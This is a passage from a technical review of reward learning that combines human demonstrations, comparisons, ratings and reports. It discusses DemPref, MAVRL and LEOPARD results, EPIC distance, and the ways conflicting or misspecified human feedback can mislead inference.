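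Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and ordinary Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations. Simulations had suggested that these amounts would work about equally well. People rated the DemPref robot better at the task and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). With IRL, the robot often gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that it didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle was moved closer.

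Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Many struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so the study mostly shows the value of comparisons for people who demonstrate badly. If the IRL system used the same formula without the denominator, the omission would have handicapped it too.

### Questions that people can answer

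The first version of DemPref chose questions by "volume removal", which favours pairs of trajectories whose comparison the robot can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice maximises this criterion, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. Information gain avoids this problem because it subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, so a pair of identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0. For the same reason, it avoids questions the person would struggle to answer, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph.

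In simulations with 100 random reward functions for each of four tasks, the robot learned faster in every task when questions were chosen by information gain rather than volume removal. Allowing the answer "about equal" reduced the number of wrong answers and helped both methods. In user studies, 15 people answered questions about driving and about a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about the real arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information gain questions easier (p < 0.005) and, in the driving and tossing tasks, also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

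### Why demonstrations come first

The proof by Bıyık and colleagues that demonstrations should come before questions compares the total information from the two orders:

1. A demonstration that the person chooses freely doesn't depend on what the robot has asked, so the same demonstration is available in either order.
2. The total information is therefore the information from the demonstration plus whatever the answers add to it.
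3. A robot that has seen the demonstration can choose questions that add the most to it. A robot that asks first has to choose without that knowledge.

On the small map, the observer can expect to learn more by seeing a demonstration before choosing a question. Before any evidence, questions about M and L each give an expected 0.48 bits. If the observer asks first and then sees a demonstration, the expected total is 0.79 bits for a question about M and 0.63 bits for one about L. If the observer sees the demonstration first, the expected total is 0.85 bits, because the observer can ask about M after a trip to the right and about L after a trip to the left.

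The argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it assumes that the robot plans the whole series optimally. DemPref instead picks one question at a time, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy method has no guarantee. Their simulations weakly support the recommendation. Over 100 runs per task with one perfect demonstration and 15 comparisons, using the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving out the demonstration altogether did much more harm than using it later.

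The result also applies only when the robot cannot influence the demonstrations. When the observer can request either a demonstration or a reward, the best order depends on each query's cost and how informative it is. In the example with costs, the observer asked for a demonstration, then a reward, then another demonstration.

None of these experiments used numerical rewards. The argument about order still applies to numerical rewards, because it requires only that the answers depend on the reward function and not on the demonstrations. Information gain can also be used with them. After two trips to the right, a numerical report about M with σ = 0.4 gives about 0.56 bits, slightly more than the yes/no question. The savings in questions may not be the same, since a precise report can give more than 1 bit when M could have many different values. People may also find "how much is this worth?"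 harder to answer than "which is better?", so a builder should measure σ before assuming that reports are better.

### Active learning with larger models

Calculating information gain reliably requires a posterior with well-calibrated uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by letting three methods choose where an expert should start each short demonstration. On random grids, QVIRL learned nearly as well as ValueWalk over 30 queries, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. When a learner is overconfident, it underestimates how much more queries would teach it, so its mistakes persist. MAVRL builds on AVRIL, so anyone using MAVRL to choose between kinds of feedback should check for the same problem.

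On the spacecraft-landing task, using QVIRL to choose starting points from 100 candidates worked much better than choosing them at random, both when it maximised information about the reward and when it used ActiveVaR, a criterion meant to reduce the risk of choosing a bad policy. These tests involved only demonstrations, but the same posterior could also be used to score reward questions.

### When the teacher chooses

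In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward function can plan which feedback to give instead of waiting for the learner's questions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward weights. For example, a preference for one trajectory over another rules out all weights that would reverse that preference. The algorithm, HSCOT, lists all the constraints that the training environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way.

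The best kind of feedback depended on how much was available. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one favours one trajectory over many alternatives. In the example grid, comparisons were nearly as informative as demonstrations after 15 to 20 pieces. With unlimited feedback, comparisons are more informative, because they can also rank bad trajectories against each other. The gains from corrections and emergency stops levelled off much earlier.

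The researchers tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 simulated environments, holding out 10 in each set. The learned rewards led to zero or nearly zero regret in the held-out environments, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to substantially more. On average, teaching with demonstrations took 4.3 environments in one set and 5.5 in the other, while teaching with emergency stops took 5.8 and 12.0. But random selection is an easy baseline to beat, and the teacher never made mistakes. A real expert also can't usually list the constraints, because doing so requires writing down the reward function. The approach is most useful for a designer who knows the objective in simulation and wants to decide which environments and kinds of feedback to use.

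### Deciding that the evidence suffices

In the example with costs, the observer stopped when no query was worth its cost. This rule considers only the next query, so it can stop too early, although Bıyık and colleagues present it as optimal. On the small map, if a demonstration costs 0.38 bits and a question costs 0.49, neither is worth its cost at the start. But if the observer requests a demonstration anyway and the expert goes right, the question becomes worth 0.53 bits. Watching once, then asking about M if the expert goes right, has an expected net gain of 0.01 bits. The loss from stopping early is tiny here, and in simulations the rule stopped close to the best point. However, Bıyık and colleagues had tuned the costs on other simulated users with known rewards, which isn't possible with real people.

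A more serious problem is that information can be useless for the decision at hand. For example, the question about M is useless on the original map after two trips to the right. Even on the map with extra doors to G and W, one answer can't improve the robot's expected return, because a "no" makes H1 nine times as probable as H2, and at exactly those odds the direct door and the route through M are equally good.

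Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose stopping when the robot's policy is probably good enough. They measure its regret relative to random behaviour:

regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − random return)

The robot calculates this regret for many reward functions drawn from the posterior and sorts the results. With 100 samples, the 95th smallest regret estimates a bound that the true regret will stay below with 95% probability. To allow for sampling error, the robot uses a higher value, in this case the 99th smallest, and stops when that value falls below the user's tolerance. This correction assumes independent samples, so with MCMC the sample count should be the effective sample size.

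On the original map, going right has zero regret under H1 and H2 and a regret of 2 under H3. H3 has a probability of 7.6% after one trip to the right and 1.3% after two, so an observer who wants 95% confidence stops after the second trip and never asks about M. On the map with extra doors, the same evidence isn't enough, because the route through M has a regret of 0.30 if H1 is true. If the expert's errors are independent, two "no" answers would raise the probability of H1 to 96%, and the robot could then take the direct door with 95% confidence.

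In simulations on a 5 × 5 grid with error-free demonstrations, the bound approached zero after five or six demonstrations and was almost always at least as high as the true regret. Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with simpler ones, such as stopping when several new demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. Stopping this way is risky if the demonstrations are repetitive. In the example with extra doors, if the expert kept demonstrating on the old map, the robot's policy would never change, and the robot would stop without having learned whether M or G is rewarded.

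## Testing whether the combination beats either source alone

If the likelihoods are right, more evidence helps on average, so a learner that gets both demonstrations and ratings should usually beat one that gets only demonstrations or only ratings. It is harder to tell whether a person with limited time should split it between the two kinds of feedback. To show why the distinction matters, the table gives the expected information from several sets of evidence on the small map, with β = 2 and questions about M that the expert answers wrongly 10% of the time.

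| Evidence | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| One trip | 0.37 |
| One question about M | 0.48 |
| Two trips | 0.57 |
| Two questions about M | 0.68 |
| One trip and one question | 0.79 |

A trip and a question together give 0.31 bits more information than one question. But a second question would add 0.20 bits, so only 0.11 come from mixing the sources. A fair test therefore needs to compare the combination with the same total number of observations from a single source.

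The test also needs a unit for the budget. Most researchers count items, although a long demonstration and a single star rating take very different amounts of effort. The person's time would be a better unit, but it is hard to measure in a simulation. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* uses a reasonable compromise. The researchers first found how many preferences, or how many demonstrations, gave moderately good results alone, and then gave the combination half of each number.

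### Measuring return and reward recovery

The usual measure of success is the return, under the true reward, of a policy trained on the learned reward. As H1 and H2 show, a high return on one map doesn't mean the learner found the right reward, so a second measure should compare the learned and true reward functions directly.

Baur and colleagues use EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance for this, a measure that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). It works as follows:

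1. Convert each reward function to a standard form that removes potential shaping: C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γ × R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ × R(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over randomly drawn steps.
3. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 when the two sets of rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are opposite. If each place has its own reward, as on the small map, ρ is the correlation between the two lists of rewards.

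Suppose H1 is true. The table compares four rewards a learner might infer, counting all four places equally. The last column adds a door from the start directly to G.

| Learned reward | EPIC distance from H1 | True return on the original map | True return with the door to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 doubled | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| H1 with 0.5 added everywhere | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H2 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
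| H3 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

H2 is as far from H1 as H3 is, although H2 leads to the best route on the original map. This is because the randomly drawn steps include impossible ones, such as going directly from the start to G, where H2 disagrees with a shaped H1. EPIC distance also ignores a constant added to every reward. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but here the constant makes the longer route through M look better than the direct door. Neither measure replaces a test in a changed environment, where the learner keeps its reward function and must find a new policy.

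### Demonstrations and ratings at equal budgets

Melo and Lopes gave every condition the same budget in their test on the 19 × 10 grid, one random sample per step. They did not claim that the mixture of actions and rewards did best, and warned that comparing the conditions directly could be misleading because the results depend so much on how sparse the reward is. With a sparse reward, we should expect the mixture to learn more slowly than actions alone. At first, a random reward report gives only about 0.05 bits, while an error-free action can give about 1 bit, so replacing half of the actions with reports would lose nearly half of the information.

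The most detailed results come from MAVRL, the variational method that fits one reward model to several kinds of feedback. Baur and colleagues tested it on three grids and three standard control tasks: swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They scaled returns so that random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

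In the main experiments, the combination received the full data sets of both sources, which for the grids meant one demonstration and 64 ratings. In a second set of experiments, every condition had the same budget of 64 items, or 256 for the spacecraft, and an automatic search chose how to divide it. A whole demonstration counted as one item.

| Task | Demonstrations | Ratings | Both, full data | Demonstrations, equal budget | Ratings, equal budget | Both, equal budget |
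|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 80.4 | 41.1 | 99.7 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 99.1 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 95.0 | 58.8 | 94.1 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 88.2 |
| Grid with traps | 46.5 | 60.4 | 82.0 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| CartPole | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 56.6 | 105.6 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 101.4 |

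With the full data, the combination clearly beat either source alone on the cliff and trap grids. Its advantage on the trap grid disappeared at equal budgets, which suggests that it came from the additional data. On the cliff grid, the combination still led at equal budgets, scoring 99.1 (standard error 0.4) compared with 61.6 (standard error 11.6) for ratings alone.

The results on the sparse grid are less clear. Runs there seem to have either succeeded or failed, and the equal-budget scores and standard errors match 15 successes in 17 runs for the pair and 11 in 17 for ratings. That gap could easily be due to chance. Every score on this grid that involves ratings fits 17 runs, while most of the others fit 20, so three runs may be missing from the ratings results.

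Even the result on the cliff grid deserves some caution. Demonstrations alone scored 80.4 there with a single demonstration but only 45.4 in the equal-budget test, which allowed more. More demonstrations shouldn't make a Bayesian learner worse, so chance or poor settings probably lowered the second score. Against the 80.4, the combination's advantage is about 19 points instead of 37. The researchers also capped demonstrations at about 16 for grids and 32 for control tasks, so the learner with only demonstrations couldn't use its whole budget, though it still won on LunarLander.

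Across the six tasks, the equal-budget scores average 91 for demonstrations plus ratings, 78 for demonstrations alone and 74 for ratings alone. This is a decent reason to combine the two when nobody knows in advance which source suits the task. However, this was the best of the six possible pairs, so some of its lead is probably luck. Four of the other five pairs averaged less than demonstrations alone, and all four kinds of feedback together averaged 79.

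Some combinations did much worse than one of their parts alone. On the sparse grid, preferences alone scored 70.0, but preferences and stops together scored 15.0. The search could have spent nearly the whole budget on preferences, so a good method should have come close to 70. The drop may be because MAVRL averages within each data set, which would make a few stops count as much as all the preferences.

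Baur and colleagues conclude that combinations consistently match or beat the best single source on the control tasks. On Acrobot and CartPole, almost every condition scored close to 100, so these tasks are of little use for comparing the methods. On LunarLander, the best combination scored 112.4, slightly below demonstrations alone.

### Reward recovery does not follow return

The next table gives the average EPIC distances with the full data, where lower is better.

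| Grid | Demonstrations | Ratings | Both | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.651 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Sparse reward | 0.456 | 0.470 | 0.520 | 0.383 |
| Traps | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.520 |

On the sparse grid, adding demonstrations to ratings raised the return from 58.8 to 94.1 but made the recovered reward less accurate than with either source alone. The learner may have put reward on cells leading to the goal, much as H2 rewards M instead of G. A robot following such a reward still reaches the goal, but EPIC distance counts the misplaced reward as an error.

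These distances are also large in absolute terms. The grid rewards depend only on the cell, so a distance of 0.481 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 with the true reward. The distance of 0.708 for demonstrations on the trap grid corresponds to essentially no correlation. At equal budgets, combining demonstrations with reward feedback recovered the reward better than either source alone only on the cliff grid.

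In the trap grid, with equal budgets, using all four kinds of feedback gave the lowest EPIC distance of any condition, 0.478, but a return of only 46.3. Preferences and ratings together gave the highest return, 75.5, despite a larger EPIC distance of 0.633. EPIC distance is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method when the goal is a good policy for a known environment.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, found a similar mismatch on simulated walking robots. They measured correlation with the true reward without first removing shaping. The learned rewards for a four-legged robot correlated well with the true one but produced mediocre policies, while rewards with a lower correlation produced nearly expert policies for a humanoid. The average correlation can be high despite errors in the few states that decide whether the robot falls over,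 or low because of errors in states that a good policy never visits.

### Changing the environment

Baur and colleagues also changed how the environment responds, then trained new policies on the same learned rewards. In the cliff and trap grids, they replaced a growing share of the robot's actions with random ones. In Acrobot they changed the relative lengths of the two links, and in LunarLander they increased gravity by up to 20% and added wind.

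After the change, the reward learned from all four kinds of feedback did better on the grids and Acrobot than rewards learned from a single kind. On LunarLander, the reward learned from demonstrations alone did better than the combined reward, as it had before the change. A baseline that copied the expert's actions performed very poorly on LunarLander, which supports Russell's argument for learning a reward instead of a policy.

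The grid results are weaker evidence for combining sources than they first appear. With the full data, the combined reward already led to better policies before the change, so its lead afterward may partly reflect that earlier advantage. The paper is also unclear about which data budget these tests used. According to its appendix, they used the equal-budget models, but the results for the related tests with corrupted feedback include baseline scores from the full-data experiments.

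The changes were also fairly mild for a test of reward recovery. Random actions make the cliff more dangerous, so they test whether the learner has correctly inferred how bad a fall is, but they don't open a new route as the door to G does. The grid rewards also depended only on the cell, which rules out S′-redistribution, the ambiguity that makes rewards learned from demonstrations fail when outcome probabilities change. A harder test would add shortcuts and let the reward depend on where each step leads.

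### Joint inference or an average of separate models

A simpler way to use several kinds of feedback is to train a reward model on each and average their predictions. Baur and colleagues compared MAVRL with this approach. The averaged models scored 54.9 on the cliff grid, 94.1 on the sparse grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on LunarLander. With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored 100.0, 100.0, 95.3 and 93.5 in the main experiments. The difference on the sparse grid may come from a single failed run, but the other three differences are large.

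Averaging fails partly because rewards learned from different kinds of feedback can be on different scales, as experiments by Metz and colleagues show. They simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and descriptions, and trained a separate neural network on each. The ratings network learned per-step rewards that add up to a rating from 1 to 10 over a segment of up to 50 steps, so a 50-step segment with the top rating averages 0.2 per step. A description gives the average reward of a group of similar steps, and the network trained on descriptions learned the simulator's own reward. That reward averages about 5 per step for an expert on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Without rescaling, the descriptions network would dominate the average only because its rewards are larger.

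Rescaling puts the models' rewards in the same units, but it doesn't account for differences in the evidence behind them. A model trained on demonstrations can only extrapolate the reward to states the expert never visited, and a plain average gives this extrapolation as much weight as another model's direct evidence. Metz and colleagues therefore also tried giving uncertain predictions less weight. A joint posterior does this automatically, provided its uncertainty is accurate.

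On HalfCheetah, the ensemble of six networks matched the best single type of feedback and clearly beat the average of the single types. On Walker2d, another walking robot, it did no better than that average. In preliminary experiments on HalfCheetah with rescaled predictions, every pair that excluded corrections beat each of its two types alone. Corrections were the weakest type, and adding them usually worsened the result. These tests varied the mix of feedback without holding the total amount fixed, so they don't show that splitting a fixed budget across types would help.

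### Joint training or one source after the other

Many earlier systems learn from demonstrations first and then refine the result with preferences. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used this order in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). The second stage may overwrite what the learner gained from the demonstrations. DemPref also collects demonstrations before comparisons, but it avoids this problem by updating a single posterior.

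LEOPARD, the method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, trains one reward network on both sources throughout training. It treats a good demonstration as preferred to whatever the robot currently does, and it finds a single well-fitting reward function rather than a posterior. The table gives the final true return and standard error in four environments. The last row shows the staged approach, using whichever of four training settings did best in each environment.

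| Feedback | HalfCheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Half of each, joint | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Half of each, staged | 1,540 ± 374 | 1 ± 163 | −1,720 ± 548 | −766 ± 216 |

The joint mixture had the highest average of the four on HalfCheetah and Cliff Walking, but its lead over demonstrations alone is smaller than the standard error of the difference. It did worse than demonstrations on Lunar Lander and Ant. The results suggest that preferences can replace half of the demonstrations with little loss in performance in three of the four environments. That is useful when demonstrations are scarce, but it doesn't show that a mixture is better than demonstrations alone. The Cliff Walking scores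 exclude runs in which the robot kept walking off the cliff, which were three of 16 for demonstrations and two of 16 for the mixture.

Joint training beat staged training in every test, but not all of the gap comes from how they combine the sources. On HalfCheetah, LEOPARD, the joint method, scored 5,020 with demonstrations alone, while DeepIRL, the older method that staged training starts with, scored at most 1,790. So 3,230 of the 4,110 points between joint and staged training were present before preferences were added. LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the staged approach could not.

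The results on the other environments provide more evidence about the effect of staging. With all the demonstrations and no preferences, DeepIRL scored −159 on Lunar Lander and 1,780 on Ant. With half the demonstrations followed by preferences, it scored −1,720 and −766. Having fewer demonstrations may explain some of the drop, but LEOPARD's scores dropped far less with the same substitution. This is consistent with the preference stage overwriting what DeepIRL had learned from the demonstrations.

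### Language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* adapts AVRIL to language models, where each word or word fragment is an action and the text so far is the state. The method learns from either preferences or demonstrations, never from separate data sets of both, so the paper doesn't test the combination.

The paper compares two ways of using the same human judgements. Each item in its preference data pairs a response that a person chose with one they rejected. One version of the method learns from both, and the other treats the chosen responses as demonstrations and ignores the rejected ones. The researchers then checked how often each learned reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. The demonstration version beat an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in five of six tests, even though the Bradley-Terry model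 was also trained on the rejected responses.

That would be impressive, but the table may contain a copying error. Five of the six scores match, to two decimal places, those of another variant that did use the rejected responses, and two different training procedures are unlikely to agree so closely.

The preference version uses each human choice to imitate the chosen response, to avoid the rejected one, and, in a separate term, to reward ranking the first above the second. This may be a good way to train a network, but a posterior built this way would count one choice as several independent pieces of evidence.

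### How much of the evidence comes from people

Human annotators provided the language-model preferences. In the other experiments described here (Melo and Lopes, Baur and colleagues, Metz and colleagues, and LEOPARD), computers generated all the feedback from a known reward.

Simulation makes many runs practical and provides the true reward, which EPIC distance requires. But it also tends to make the learner's task easier. In the main MAVRL experiments, the simulated people largely followed the likelihoods that the model assumes. Baur and colleagues also placed the rating cutpoints so that each of the five ratings occurred about equally often, which makes ratings unusually informative. Sophie's teachers, by contrast, gave positive rewards about 70% of the time. Simulated preferences can also make learning easier. In the LEOPARD experiments on Cliff Walking, they came from a shaped reward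 that increases towards the goal, to imitate human intuition about progress.

The DemPref study with 15 people is closer to real use, but it tested a mixture against demonstrations alone and not against comparisons alone. A direct test would give people the same number of minutes for demonstrations, for ratings and for a mixture of both. Researchers could not calculate a true return or an EPIC distance if each person used a private objective. They could assign everyone a known reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β, or ask people to judge the resulting behaviour without knowing which feedback produced it.

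## Handling actions and feedback that contradict each other

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* illustrates conflicting sources with Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. She may have asked for toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. The observer doesn't know which explanation is right, but at least one of the two likelihoods must be wrong.

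Suppose the value of cake is the only unknown. Alice's statement implies a value of 0 and her choices imply a value of 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, multiplying the likelihoods gives a posterior with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1/√2 = 0.71. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 2.89, which excludes both 0 and 3. The observer is now more certain than either source justifies, and the estimate is a value that neither source supports.

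The standard deviation would be 0.71 however far apart the sources were. If Alice's choices had put cake at 30, the posterior would be just as narrow, centred on 15. The only sign of the disagreement is the height of the product before normalisation. Its peak, at 1.5, is 11% as high as it would be if the sources agreed, and normalising removes this difference.

### Checking for a conflict

If both noise levels are right, the difference between the two estimates should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The gap of 3 is 2.1 times that, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. This is a good reason to investigate, but not proof of a problem. With 20 unknown values, at least one gap this large would occur by chance about half the time. The builder should then test all the gaps together by dividing each one by its expected standard deviation, adding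 up the squares, and comparing the total with a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom.

With a list of hypotheses, the builder can use the current posterior to predict each new piece of evidence before adding it. Suppose the expert on the small map goes right five times and then reports that L is worth 0.9, with σ = 0.4. After the five trips, nearly all the probability is on H1 and H2, which both put L at 0, so the report is 2.25 standard deviations from the prediction. But adding the report raises the probability of H3 only from 0.00006 to 0.0008, so someone who looked only at the posterior would not notice the conflict.

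A conflict can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or mistaken expert | Alice wants to eat less cake but gives in when she is tired | Conflicts cluster in certain situations, and the expert regrets some of the choices |
| Demonstration staged to teach | The expert makes a detour to show that a place is safe | Loops and detours that cost the expert something |
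| Feedback about the policy instead of the reward | A trainer praises a step because it is an improvement | The same step earns praise early in training and blame later |
| Wrong choice set | The expert never noticed a better option | The expert never takes an option that the model considers attractive, or takes one that it considers impossible |
| True reward outside the hypothesis space | The expert cares about something the model leaves out | The expert's actions look almost random under every hypothesis |

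### Demonstrations meant to teach

People behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who favours demonstrations from which an observer would infer the right reward:

P(demonstration | R) ∝ P(R | demonstration)^α

The right-hand side uses the posterior of an observer who assumes the expert is just doing the task. The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations.

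In one experiment, 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. Half of the people just did the task. The other half knew that another person would learn from watching their path and use that knowledge on a different grid. These teachers visited more of the safe colours and often moved back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other half.

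This behaviour can create a contradiction even if the teacher is competent and honest. Suppose the goal is one step away and worth 10, but the teacher first steps onto an orange tile and back to show that orange is safe. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delay reduces the value of the goal to 8.1. A learner who thinks the teacher is just doing the task must either treat the detour as a mistake or infer that orange is worth at least 1.9. If the teacher then reports that orange is worth 0, the two sources disagree.

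Ho and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm learned the true rewards better from teaching than from ordinary behaviour. However, they had restricted the coloured tiles to values of zero or less, so the algorithm could not assign positive values to safe tiles. Without that restriction, loops over safe tiles might have led it to do so.

Should the builder then assume that the expert is teaching? Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that wrongly assuming teaching is at least as bad as wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour. Call a learner literal if it assumes ordinary behaviour. The proof has two main steps:

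1. A teacher chooses demonstrations to help a literal learner, so that learner does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is just doing the task.
2. If the person is just doing the task, the literal learner has the right model, so a learner that looks for hidden lessons can't do better.

They also tested both kinds of learner on the data from the coloured-tile experiment. The literal learner did slightly, but not significantly, better even when people were trying to teach. One reason may be that people vary, since the teaching model fit better than the ordinary one for only 70% of the people meant to be teaching. The candidate rewards again gave each coloured tile a value of 0 or −2, so the learners in this test also could not make the mistake about orange tiles. The literal model is a reasonable default, but a builder whose candidate rewards include positive values should ask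 the expert whether a demonstration includes deliberate detours.

A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring their rewards. Milli and Dragan give an example with two rewards and three behaviours in which one model makes the data four times as probable as another does. But under the better predictor, one of the behaviours is equally likely for both rewards, so observing it provides no information about which reward is correct. The other model exaggerates how much that behaviour favours the second reward, but inferring the second reward from it is right two times out of three. The better predictor gives the correct rewards a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse one. (The paper prints an expression equal to 0.099 for the second figure, but its tables give 0.148.) Predicting behaviour well is therefore not enough to show that a likelihood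 is suitable for inference.

### Options the expert never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper also says they prefer to save money, that statement will contradict the purchase.

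The researchers simulated such mistakes in four gridworlds containing lava. They measured regret as the return the robot lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Average regret was highest, at 2.06, when the robot's set included a best option that the person didn't have and left out some options that the person did have. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus extra ones, including the best option, and about zero when the sets partly overlapped and both contained the best option. The median was zero in every case. One of the 24 results behind the 2.06 average accounted for half of the total regret, so this mistake usually does no harm but occasionally causes a large loss.

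In one such failure, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the person could also have taken several shorter routes with even less lava. Since the person had apparently picked the route that was longest and had the most lava, the robot concluded that they liked long routes and lava. A direct report that lava is bad would have exposed the mistake, because it doesn't depend on which routes the person considered.

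Freedman and colleagues suggest using a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But a large set isn't always safe. In another of their tests, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's set included one more route that avoided the lava altogether. The extra route led to a regret of 0.67. The earlier example of the unnoticed taxi has the same problem. Asking which options the expert considered is better than relying on a large set.

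### A reward that no hypothesis describes

A robot's reward hypotheses may also omit something the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If none of the robot's hypotheses includes distance to the table, the robot will explain the push using the features they do include. Keeping a full posterior doesn't help, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

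They solve this by inferring β together with the reward. If some hypothesis explains the person's actions well, β will be high for that hypothesis. If none does, β will be low for all of them, and the robot will sensibly learn little from the person's actions.

An expert on the small map might go right on dry days and left on wet days. The expert is perfectly consistent, but the model doesn't include the weather. If half the days are wet, the best-fitting β is zero under all three hypotheses. The builder might conclude that the expert is careless, unless they notice that the apparent mistakes all happen on wet days.

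Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can confuse a concept missing from its hypotheses with slight noise, especially when those hypotheses are flexible enough to explain almost any single action. The remedy is to collect more varied evidence until no hypothesis can explain all of it. Reward reports can supply some of that variety.

### Can reports separate preferences from irrationality?

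All these diagnoses assume something about how the expert turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never justify such an assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many pairs produce the same one. For Alice, they include:

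- She likes cake and is good at getting what she likes.
- She dislikes cake and reliably chooses what she dislikes.
- She has no preferences, and eating cake is just what she does.

Watching Alice in more environments doesn't rule out any of these pairs of planner and reward function, because each pair can reproduce her behaviour everywhere. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is possible. No policy guarantees a robot low regret either, because under some reward function its regret will be at least half of the largest regret possible.

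Simplicity alone isn't enough to identify what Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a program for Alice's behaviour, a few more lines can specify that the reward is 1 for whatever she does and that she takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A realistic account also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each bias is, so it is probably longer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish Alice's reward from its negative.

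The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as the many failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument about reversed signs is stronger. It extends the earlier result that we can infer only β times the reward from actions. An expert with β = −2 who values G at −1 goes right on the small map exactly as often as one with β = 2 who values G at 1. Bayesian IRL avoids the problem by assuming β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it defines what counts as acting well and can't come from observation alone.

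A reward report, such as Alice saying whether she likes cake, is also behaviour, so the observer still needs a rule that connects it to her reward. The table shows four experts on the small map who act identically but differ in what they want or say.

| True value of G | β | How the expert reports | Trips to the right | Reported value of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Accurately | 86% | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | With the sign reversed | 86% | 1 |
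| 1 | 2 | With the sign reversed | 86% | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | Accurately | 86% | −1 |

The first two experts produce the same evidence, as do the last two, so the argument applies to reports too. The Gaussian likelihood picks out the accurate reporters only because it assumes that errors average to zero. That assumption holds only if reporters are honest and have insight into their own preferences. Alice lacks honesty if she asks for toast to impress her friends, and she lacks insight if she sincerely but wrongly believes she prefers toast. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people often don't notice their own biases.

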